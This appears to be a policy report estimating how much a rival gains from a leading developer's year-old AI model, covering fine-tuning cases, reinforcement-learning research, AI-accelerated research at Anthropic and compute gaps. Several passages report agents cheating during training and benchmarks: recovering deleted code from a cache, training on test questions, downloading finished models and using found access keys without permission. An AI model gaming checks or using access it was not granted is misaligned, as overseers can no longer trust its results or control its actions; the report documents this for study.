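Scaffolds and training can achieve more together. Harvey tested models on legal due diligence, where a task can involve up to 80 million tokens of documents. No standard combination of model and scaffold met more than 43.8 percent of the grading criteria. A scaffold that let a main model divide the documents among assistants brought GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, to 46.1 percent. Harvey then fine-tuned GLM on GLM's own most thorough attempts, without using a stronger model as a teacher.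 The score rose to 60.1 percent, largely because the training corrected GLM's tendency to delegate too little.

### What DeepSeek got out of one pretrained model

DeepSeek released V3, a conventional chat model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built from the same pretrained weights, in January 2025. In the main experiment, DeepSeek rewarded the pretrained model for correct answers without giving it worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. The finished R1, which also had some fine-tuning, scored 79.8 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for OpenAI's o1.

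The reinforcement learning took less than two weeks on 512 chips. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours in all, roughly 5 percent of the 2.8 million it had used for V3, though this omits failed experiments. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, including pretraining, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. R1 came out only four months after OpenAI showed the first version of o1, and other developers also produced reasoning models within months.

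This is an alarming precedent for a leader, but it arose in unusual circumstances. V3's pretrained weights had received almost none of the training that makes a model reason, and a new method for that training had just proved very effective. If a leader had shared such a model in late 2024, the recipient could have made up most of the delay in weeks, at least in mathematics. But a frontier model from 2025 has already had this kind of training.

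DeepSeek's next models are a better guide, because they came from further training of models that could already reason. In May 2025 DeepSeek released an updated R1, built on the same pretrained model. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a newer set of problems, rose from 70 to 87.5 percent. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning, since the average answer grew from about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. By December 2025 DeepSeek had trained descendants of the original V3 weights on additional text equal to roughly an eighth of the original amount, and had done post-training that cost more than 10 percent as much as pretraining. The result, V3.2, scored 93.1 percent on the same test, close to the 94.6 percent of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

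So pretrained weights about a year old supported a model roughly four months behind the frontier in mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledged that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models and attributed this to its smaller pretraining run. A recipient should expect the same pattern from an older model, with good progress on problems that have checkable answers and much less on breadth of knowledge. DeepSeek also understood V3 better than any recipient would understand a leader's model.

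### American products built on Chinese weights

Outsiders have now done similar work on weights they did not train. *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* ("Chinese open-weight models are joining the global AI supply chain faster"; Wu, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Cursor, Harvey and the American start-up Cognition among the foreign companies that have trained Kimi models further. These companies are in much the same position as a recipient that has the weights but not the training recipe, except that the models they start from are only weeks or months old.

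Cursor has published the most detail. It started with Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, and had Composer 2 ready in March. Cursor trained the model further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks, in the scaffold its customers use. The table compares K2.5, Composer 2 and the highest-scoring rival Cursor lists. The rows marked "published scores" use the developers' own figures for K2.5 and the rival.

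| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best rival | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench, Cursor's private test | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench, Cursor's scaffold | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench, published scores | 50.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 41% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's scaffold | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, published scores | 73.0 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 15% |

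Composer 2 therefore moved an estimated 15 to 91 percent of the way to the frontier, depending on the test and the scaffold. The highest figure comes from tasks that Cursor's own engineers supplied, and Cursor trained the model for this kind of work. Still, the gains are over a model that Moonshot had already post-trained, which makes them more relevant than most of the 2023 estimates.

Composer 2.5 followed in May, built on the same Kimi weights. It scored 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench, about the same as Claude Opus 4.7 (69.4) but far below GPT-5.5 (82.7), according to Cursor's *Composer* page. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2, up from 52.2 for Composer 2 and within two points of the best rival. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that an outside ranking of coding agents by Artificial Analysis placed Composer 2.5 third.

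These gains took a lot of compute. Cursor says that 85 percent of the compute in Composer 2.5 went into its own training and only 15 percent into Moonshot's, so Cursor used between five and six times as much compute to improve the model as Moonshot had used to make it. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pretraining K2 and K2.5 took about 6 × 10^24 operations in total. Cursor's share would then be around 3 × 10^25, close to Epoch AI's guess for all of o1's training. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

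Much of the work was finding problems the model could still learn from. Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor kept making harder ones. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it until the program's tests pass. The model also learned to cheat, in one case by recovering deleted code from a leftover cache file. A recipient would need engineers who can spot such cheating, though Cursor already uses earlier Composer models to set up some of the training environments.

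Training on smaller budgets has produced smaller or narrower improvements. Harvey trained Kimi K3 for two months on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips to make Tenet, a model for legal work. Tenet completes almost twice as many tasks as K3 on Harvey's main benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 10 percent to just under 20. On contract work the gain was 2 points, and on tests of legal knowledge the two models perform about equally. Fireworks AI, which helped with the training, puts the cost per task at $5.92 for Tenet and $5.62 for K3. According to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, the extra training almost certainly took well under a third of the compute that went into K3.

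Thomson Reuters reports substantial improvements to two of Alibaba's Qwen models after three months of work by at most three dozen people, using no more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. Many companies could run a project of this size, and a government could do so more easily. But the leader also advances during those months, so a recipient that spends three months making improvements worth three months of progress does not narrow the gap.

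### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

How far a recipient could go with more compute depends partly on what reinforcement learning does, which is disputed. One side thinks it mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2 percent of its attempts, and training raises this to 60 percent. The improvement is very useful, but even before this training, the model had a 98 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 attempts. If all gains are of this kind, post-training can approach the limit set by pretraining but not exceed it.

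Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if any of a given number of attempts succeeded. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models usually overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds. In one comparison on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each, the original model solved every problem the trained one did, plus four more.

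Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64 percent chance of finding the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue's group read the successful attempts at the hardest problems and found sound reasoning in most cases. But later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only attempts whose reasoning was also correct, and the trained model stayed ahead however many attempts each model had.

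*ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after much longer training. They gave the smallest of R1's distilled students more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. This took about 16,000 GPU-hours, which is a lot for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On some kinds of puzzle, the trained model regularly solved problems that the original had failed at every attempt. Performance improved most in the original model's weakest areas. In some areas where it was already strong, including mathematics, training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, much as Yue's group had found.

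Cursor's results with a far larger model, Composer 2, support Nvidia's side, though they come from one company and cover one type of work. During reinforcement learning, both the model's average score and its best score over several attempts rose on problems that Cursor had held back from training.

The two findings may apply to different problems. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial reasoning tasks, so they knew what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new ability only when the model had some relevant knowledge to build on, pretraining had left room for improvement, and the training problems were hard for the model but not out of reach. The last condition fits the arithmetic of the eight attempts, where the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves.

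### How much room the leader has left

If this is right, a recipient would gain least in the areas where the leader has trained the model most. The leader has presumably used up most of the useful problems in mathematics and common programming, and the shared model will solve nearly all the easy ones and fail nearly all the rest. That is the main objection to using the results from Cursor and DeepSeek to predict a recipient's gains. Moonshot has much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, and may have left more room for improvement in K2.5 than a leader would leave in a frontier model.

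The objection is weaker in fields the leader neglected, plausibly including legal work. A recipient might care most about an area nobody had trained the model for, such as a national language, a particular industry or a type of weapon. It could then be much less than twelve months behind in that area, while its general system stayed near the intended lag.

The objection also assumes that training methods don't improve. If researchers publish something as effective as reinforcement learning for reasoning during the twelve months of delay, the leader will not have applied it to the model it hands over, but the recipient can. In an ordinary year, new methods will add less than that. The updated R1 and V3.2 suggest they can still add several months of progress on mathematics, though in both cases a good part of the improvement came from using more compute on methods DeepSeek already had.

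A newer model can also quickly erase the benefit of further training. In July 2026 Cognition released SWE-1.7, a coding model it made by further training Kimi K2.7. Some of that training was for trustworthiness rather than capability, because K2.7 completed 87 percent of the tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns (Cognition 2026). SWE-1.7 scores 54.6 on the company's own benchmark, according to Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin*. Kimi K3, the next generation, scores 58.2 without any training by Cognition, and Claude Fable 5 scores 64.9. At least for coding, waiting for the next model would have helped more than specialist training on the previous one.

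Cursor seems to have reached a similar judgement. After two rounds of training on K2.5, it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It may also want to stop depending on a Chinese supplier, but it would have less reason to pay for a new model if it believed K2.5 could take it to the frontier.

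## How much does an older model speed up AI research?

Help with research lasts longer than extra training on a particular model. Cognition's extra training of one Kimi model lost most of its value when the next Kimi came out. If an older model helps the recipient discover a better training method, the recipient can keep using that method after retiring the model, and later discoveries can build on it. Unlike the other routes, help with research changes the recipient's research speed, so its effect grows with time. Whether it narrows the gap depends on how much slower research goes with last year's model than with the leader's newest one.

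### The parts of the work a model can do

AI researchers repeatedly pick an idea, write code to test it, run an experiment and study the results. Models took on the coding first. They can now also start experiments, notice when one crashes, fix and restart it, and search the results for what went wrong. They are worst at choosing which idea should get computing time, because it may take months to find out whether a choice was good, and no program can grade it in the meantime.

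Other steps are limited by hardware. A test that needs 1,000 chips for a week takes a week even if a model writes the code faster than a person would. A model can shorten the test by making the code more efficient, or by finding a smaller test that answers the same question. But a lab whose chips are all busy can't run more experiments just because it has more ideas. People can also become the slow step. At Anthropic, human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

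Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

If a model did half the work of a research project instantly, the project would only go twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Past a certain point, a lab therefore gains more from a model that can do new kinds of tasks than from one that does the same tasks faster.

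For most of this work, unlike the other routes, an API is nearly as good as the weights. But using the API would require the recipient to send its code and research plans to the leader's machines, which a rival might refuse to do. With the weights, the recipient could also train the model to be a better researcher. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a large supply of practice tasks for this purpose, in which a model learns from records of its own attempts to train other models.

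### Trials and surveys of AI users

In the first half of 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, ran the best-known trial of AI assistance. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19 percent longer with AI. They had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they thought it had saved about 20 percent.

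That result is weak evidence about today's models, but it is a reason for caution about older ones. A recipient on a twelve-month delay would have started working with models of that generation in early 2026.

By then METR (2026) had tried to repeat the experiment and found that it could not trust the data. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to do even some of their tasks without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not measure time properly when a developer ran several AI agents at once. Posts announcing an 18 percent productivity gain therefore misread the study, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research*. Based on conversations with participants, METR does think AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026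 than a year before.

In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that the tools had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Dividing each year's figure by the next gives a rough estimate of how much value someone would produce with year-old tools compared with current ones. The result is about 65 percent for 2026 and, based on the forecast, 80 percent for 2027. METR's own trial shows that people judge these effects badly, but the ratios may be more reliable than the figures themselves, because a person who exaggerates both years by the same factor still gets the ratio right.

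### Research at Anthropic

Surveys of ordinary users cannot measure how much a frontier developer gains from its own newest models. Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors. Its paper *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies that researchers get through more than twice as much work under every standard economic model he tried, though some of his colleagues disagree.

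Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It is one of three measurements proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to help the public follow what happens inside AI companies. In February the share was below 1 percent. On this measure, a recipient whose best model in August was six months old would have had an assistant that could lead almost nothing. That model might still have written most of the recipient's code, since leading a project is much harder than helping with one.

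The most thorough study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

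The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. One possible reason is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

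METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But METR also found that, without human help, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Anthropic's own numbers are close to METR's. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher outside Anthropic, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz,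 2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone gives a speed-up of 1.7 times, rather than the full doubling. If the lower figure of 1.4 is right, the same reasoning gives about 1.3 for AI alone.

We can estimate how much older models would help a recipient from how much they sped up Anthropic's work when it used them. One version of Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. Suppose a recipient in November used May's models as well as Anthropic had in May, and resembled Anthropic in every other way. It would advance at 1.2 ÷ 1.7, or 71 percent, of Anthropic's pace, compared with 59 percent if it had no AI. Those models would be only six months old. Models from November 2025 would presumably have helped less, since METR thinks other causes probably contributed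 to the acceleration in late 2025.

This may understate how much older models help. Anthropic's engineers also learned to use AI better between May and November, and a recipient could use the newer methods with an older model if it knew them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including some about bottlenecks and algorithmic progress, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A recipient that got the weights without such information would have to find out for itself where the model saves or wastes time.

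### Models that do the research themselves

Researchers can compare strong and weak models directly by testing them on research tasks. METR's staff found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models did much worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its employees considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). People also outperformed the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

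AI agents can produce good research when they have a score to improve. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers. Each kind of failure could be measured, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again.

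*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests the skill a recipient would probably want most. An agent gets a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, one GPU and ten hours, and has to post-train the model to score as high as it can. When the test appeared in March, the best agent's models averaged 23.2 percent. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1 percent, but were made with far more time and compute. Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found.

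By November the scores were much higher. The table shows some of the results from *TrainExplorer* (2026), a paper by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes. A framework is the scaffold that organises the agent's work.

| Model | Framework | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | AutoTrainess | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 36.2 |
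| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Code | 31.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | TrainExplorer | 39.0 |

OpenAI's scores nearly doubled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so using an older model is a large disadvantage here. But AutoTrainess raised GPT-5.4 almost to the level of GPT-5.5 by giving the agent a structured procedure based on human expertise in training models. The TrainExplorer framework raised the open-weight GLM-5.2 above GPT-5.6 Sol. It supplies the agent with methods from more than 300 papers and makes it change one thing at a time, so the agent can tell which change helped. It also addresses the agents' poor judgement about when to switch methods. In Claude Code without the framework, GLM-5.2 rarely abandoned its first method and changed strategy in 9.5 percent of cases, compared with 37.5 percent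 in TrainExplorer.

A recipient could therefore use a better framework to partly compensate for having an older model. It is less clear whether that would narrow the gap, because the leader could also use TrainExplorer, and nobody has reported how GPT-5.6 Sol does in it. The averages also depend heavily on single tests. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on four of the seven benchmarks but finished behind it overall, mainly because the models that Kimi trained to use software tools scored about 10 percent, while GPT's scored 94 percent. The tests were also small. None of the trained models had more than 4 billion parameters, and ten hours on one GPU is a poor guide to a training run that occupies thousands of chips and in which a lab could perhaps recover from only one failure.

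Developers behind the frontier already use their own models to speed up AI research. MiniMax reported in March 2026 that its M2.7 model could handle 30 to 50 percent of the workflow in its reinforcement-learning research. It also had the model improve a programming scaffold through more than 100 rounds of changes and tests without human help, which raised the score on an internal evaluation by 30 percent. By Amdahl's law, fully automating 30 to 50 percent of the work would make research 1.4 to 2 times as fast, or less if people spend time checking what the model has done. Because a recipient like MiniMax already has this help, an older model from the leader would speed up its research only to the extent that it is better than the recipient's own model.

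### What a year of age costs

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in twelve months (12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings), so when the leader's model has a time horizon of 27 hours, a twelve-month-old model has one of about 2.7 hours. The recipient's newest model may be seventeen months old by the time the next one arrives, and a model that old would have a time horizon of about one hour.

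An older model is still far more than a tenth as useful as a newer one. Much of research consists of short tasks that both models can do, such as plotting results or fixing an error. An engineer can also divide a 27-hour job into ten parts and give them to the older model one at a time. But dividing the job and checking each part takes human time, which AI does not speed up. An older model can therefore take over less of the work, and the work it does take over gets done more slowly.

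Amdahl's law shows how this might affect two labs with equal staff and compute. The inputs in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Lab | Share of work sped up | Speed-up of that share | Overall speed | Compared with leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader with its newest model | 70% | 10 times | 2.7 | 100% |
| Recipient with no AI | none | none | 1.0 | 37% |
| Recipient with its own weaker model | 40% | 4 times | 1.4 | 53% |
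| Recipient with the shared model | 50% | 5 times | 1.7 | 62% |
| Recipient that uses the shared model more widely | 70% | 5 times | 2.3 | 84% |

With the shared model, the recipient's research speed is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.7 times its speed without AI. The leader's is 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.07), or about 2.7 times. Sharing therefore raises a recipient that had no AI from 37 to 62 percent of the leader's speed, which is still too slow to catch up.

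The gain is smaller for a recipient that has its own model, which is the more realistic case for any serious rival. If that model already brought the recipient to 53 percent, the shared one makes its research about 17 percent faster.

The last row shows how a recipient might do better than the leader expects. If the recipient used the shared model for as much of its work as the leader uses its newest model for, it would reach 84 percent, even though the shared model would still be half as fast. It would have to break long projects into pieces small enough for an old model and build tests that catch the model's mistakes without a person reading everything. The better frameworks on PostTrainBench show that some of this is possible. It would be hardest on long, poorly defined projects, where the two models differ most.

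### A model that could do research alone

A model that assists researchers multiplies their output. Suppose the leader has 1,000 researchers and the recipient has 50. If the model makes each of them five times as productive, the leader has the equivalent of 5,000 researchers and the recipient 250, so the leader still has twenty times as much research labour. A model that could do research alone would add to each side's labour instead. If the leader runs enough copies to replace 10,000 researchers, and the recipient's older model can replace only half as many, the leader has the equivalent of 11,000 researchers and the recipient 5,050. The recipient's labour has risen from 5 percent of the leader's to 46 percent. Such a model would therefore do more than an assistant to help a recipient catch up, especially a country or company with few experts.

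The threshold can be set at several points. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) calls AI "adequate" in a field once it could make some progress there without people, however slowly. Full automation of AI research comes later, when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25 percent of its speed on relevant benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues use a different marker, the superhuman AI researcher. A company with such an AI would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

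Models now due for handover under a twelve-month delay are well short of all three. According to a review by METR (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, could not carry out research and development by itself in key fields. Anthropic's models of July 2026 are harder to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Those models would reach a recipient in July 2027.

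Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher to arrive sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, thinks full automation is as likely to come after 2040 as before. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil sees about a 20 percent chance of an explosion of progress before 2029 that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. If Erdil is right, shared models will remain assistants for many years. Either way, a leader may not get much notice, because an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*. A leader that agrees now to share models after a fixed delay therefore cannot know what sort of model it will have to share in two years.

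*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known account of a rival obtaining such a model. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months. OpenBrain's first research model, Agent-1, initially makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. By January 2027, Agent-2 makes it three times as fast. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February. OpenBrain then builds Agent-3, which makes progress four times as fast and later ten times, and by September it has Agent-4, which makes progress about 50 times as fast. DeepCent is still behind in the autumn, but by only about two months.

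The theft is alarming for a leader because it removes about two thirds of the lead, but the spies take a model that OpenBrain has only just begun to use. If OpenBrain had instead been sharing its models after twelve months, DeepCent would have received Agent-2 in January 2028, by which time OpenBrain has superintelligence in the scenario. DeepCent's model would have tripled the speed of research, while OpenBrain's would have multiplied it by fifty or more. In that case, a twelve-month delay protects the leader very well and gives the recipient a strong reason not to wait for the handover. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe of a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the weights, if an American company trained one soon.

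The scenario's speed-ups are assumptions chosen to illustrate a forecast, but they have held up better than many critics expected. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the actual acceleration from AI is now five months ahead of the scenario.

The main objection to the threshold argument is that a lab with 10,000 AI researchers would not have enough chips to run all their experiments. *AI 2027* allows for this. In its scenario, OpenBrain runs enough copies of Agent-3 to match 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast.

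Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model of the constraint in which research labour and compute for experiments are equally important, and methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of each. With the same compute, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.2 (√10) times as fast. Cotra estimates that methods at Anthropic must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace, since training compute is still growing at its old rate. Squaring this gives a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

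Estimates differ on how much faster labour must become to double the pace of overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that fivefold would be enough, and gives about eightfold as the figure from the AI Futures Project's model. It rejects Anthropic's estimate, which implied roughly fortyfold. METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

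The compute bottleneck limits how much AI labour speeds up research at both labs, which narrows the leader's advantage from having a newer model. Suppose the newest model multiplies the leader's research labour by ten and the older one multiplies the recipient's by four, and the two labs are otherwise equal. Under Cotra's square root, which is an exponent of 0.5 on labour, the recipient's methods improve at √(4 ÷ 10), or 63 percent, of the leader's speed. If compute matters much more than labour and the exponent is 0.2, the figure rises to 83 percent. If labour matters more and the exponent is 0.8, it falls to 48 percent.

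The older model is therefore closest in value to the newest one when chips are the main limit on research. Neither model helps much then, and the lab with more chips pulls ahead whatever models the other lab receives. When ideas and effort are scarcer than chips, an older model can help a small lab a great deal, but the leader gains even more from the newer model it has not yet shared.

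## Does the recipient have the compute, and does it need the older model?

An older model helps little if the recipient lacks the compute to use it or already has a better one. This is true whether the recipient distils the model, generates training data with it, trains it further or uses it as a research assistant. Few recipients have both the compute and the need, because most countries and companies with enough chips to build on the shared model have good models of their own.

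### Chips for running, training and testing

Suppose one copy of the shared model runs on eight chips, and a recipient with 100,000 chips uses 60 percent of them for experiments and 20 percent for training. The remaining 20,000 chips can run 2,500 copies. A leader that has a million chips and divides them the same way can run 25,000 copies of a model that size, and ten times as many experiments.

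Real differences in compute can be larger. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on their final training runs, even though they could copy published methods and learn from other companies' models. A shared model saves the recipient the cost of developing an equivalent, but the recipient still has to pay for the experiments needed to improve on it, which are probably the larger expense from then on.

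In April 2026 Epoch AI thought China was unlikely to gain much ground in the next two or three years. American companies were building data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls and weak domestic production held Chinese companies back. Smuggling or renting chips could help them sooner, and China's own factories might catch up later.

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, includes an extreme case of plentiful ideas and few chips, in which a government hides the equivalent of about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips in a secret project. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research and development. The secret project can read all the public research, but it has about 1/200 of the open projects' combined compute. In Cotra's model, where methods improve in proportion to the square root of compute, the secret project would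 make its own discoveries at about 7 percent of the open projects' speed, even if it had as much research labour. The scenario's plan relies mainly on adding chips to make progress, because better algorithms, unlike chips, could leak to a secret project.

These numbers are assumptions in a scenario, and the group's members had different intuitions about secret projects. The group's median estimate of how many chips a cheating government could divert was higher, at about 1.5 million before allowing for detection.

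Besides, 500,000 chips is a small number only by comparison. Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could repeat Cursor's share of Composer 2.5's training, around 3 × 10^25 operations, in under two days.

A recipient with that many chips could therefore improve a shared model considerably but could not keep pace with a leader that had 200 times as many.

### Cheaper training helps both sides

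A follower might hope that chips will matter less as training gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Their model explains why falling costs need not close the gap:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Both kinds of progress have an *access effect*, which makes a given level of performance cheaper, and a *performance effect*, which improves the performance available for a given budget.

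Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on each model and a follower spends $100 million, and efficiency rises tenfold every two years. In two years the follower can afford a model as good as the leader's present one. By then the leader's $1 billion buys a model that would cost $10 billion today, so the follower is still two years behind. If the leader also doubles its spending every year and the follower doesn't, the follower still matches the leader's present model in two years, but it then needs another 3.2 years to match the model the leader has at the two-year mark. Leaders have raised their spending quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

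Pilz and colleagues point out that a leader can let others past this barrier by releasing its weights. If the follower in the example received a one-year-old model, its lag would fall from two years to one. But with its $100 million, it could still only train a model from scratch that matched what the leader had two years ago, which would be worse than the model it received. It would do better to spend the money on improving the shared model.

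A recipient can close the gap on tasks where better performance eventually stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement has little value. If last year's model already does a job as well as anyone needs, a twelve-month delay gives the leader no advantage. But in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, even a small lead can be very valuable.

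In the basic model, everyone gets the same efficiency improvements. In practice, leading developers discover many of them first and increasingly keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues also stress that large training runs require skilled researchers, so chips alone do not produce a powerful model.

### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured followers are Chinese developers and the makers of open-weight models, two groups that overlap heavily. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the dates at which different developers reach a given score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of them private, and used much the same method as Epoch AI to assess Zhipu's latest model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared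 open and closed models on cyber tasks.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
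| Clark, citing AISI | Open-weight models on cyber, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Clark, citing AISI | Open-weight models on cyber, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

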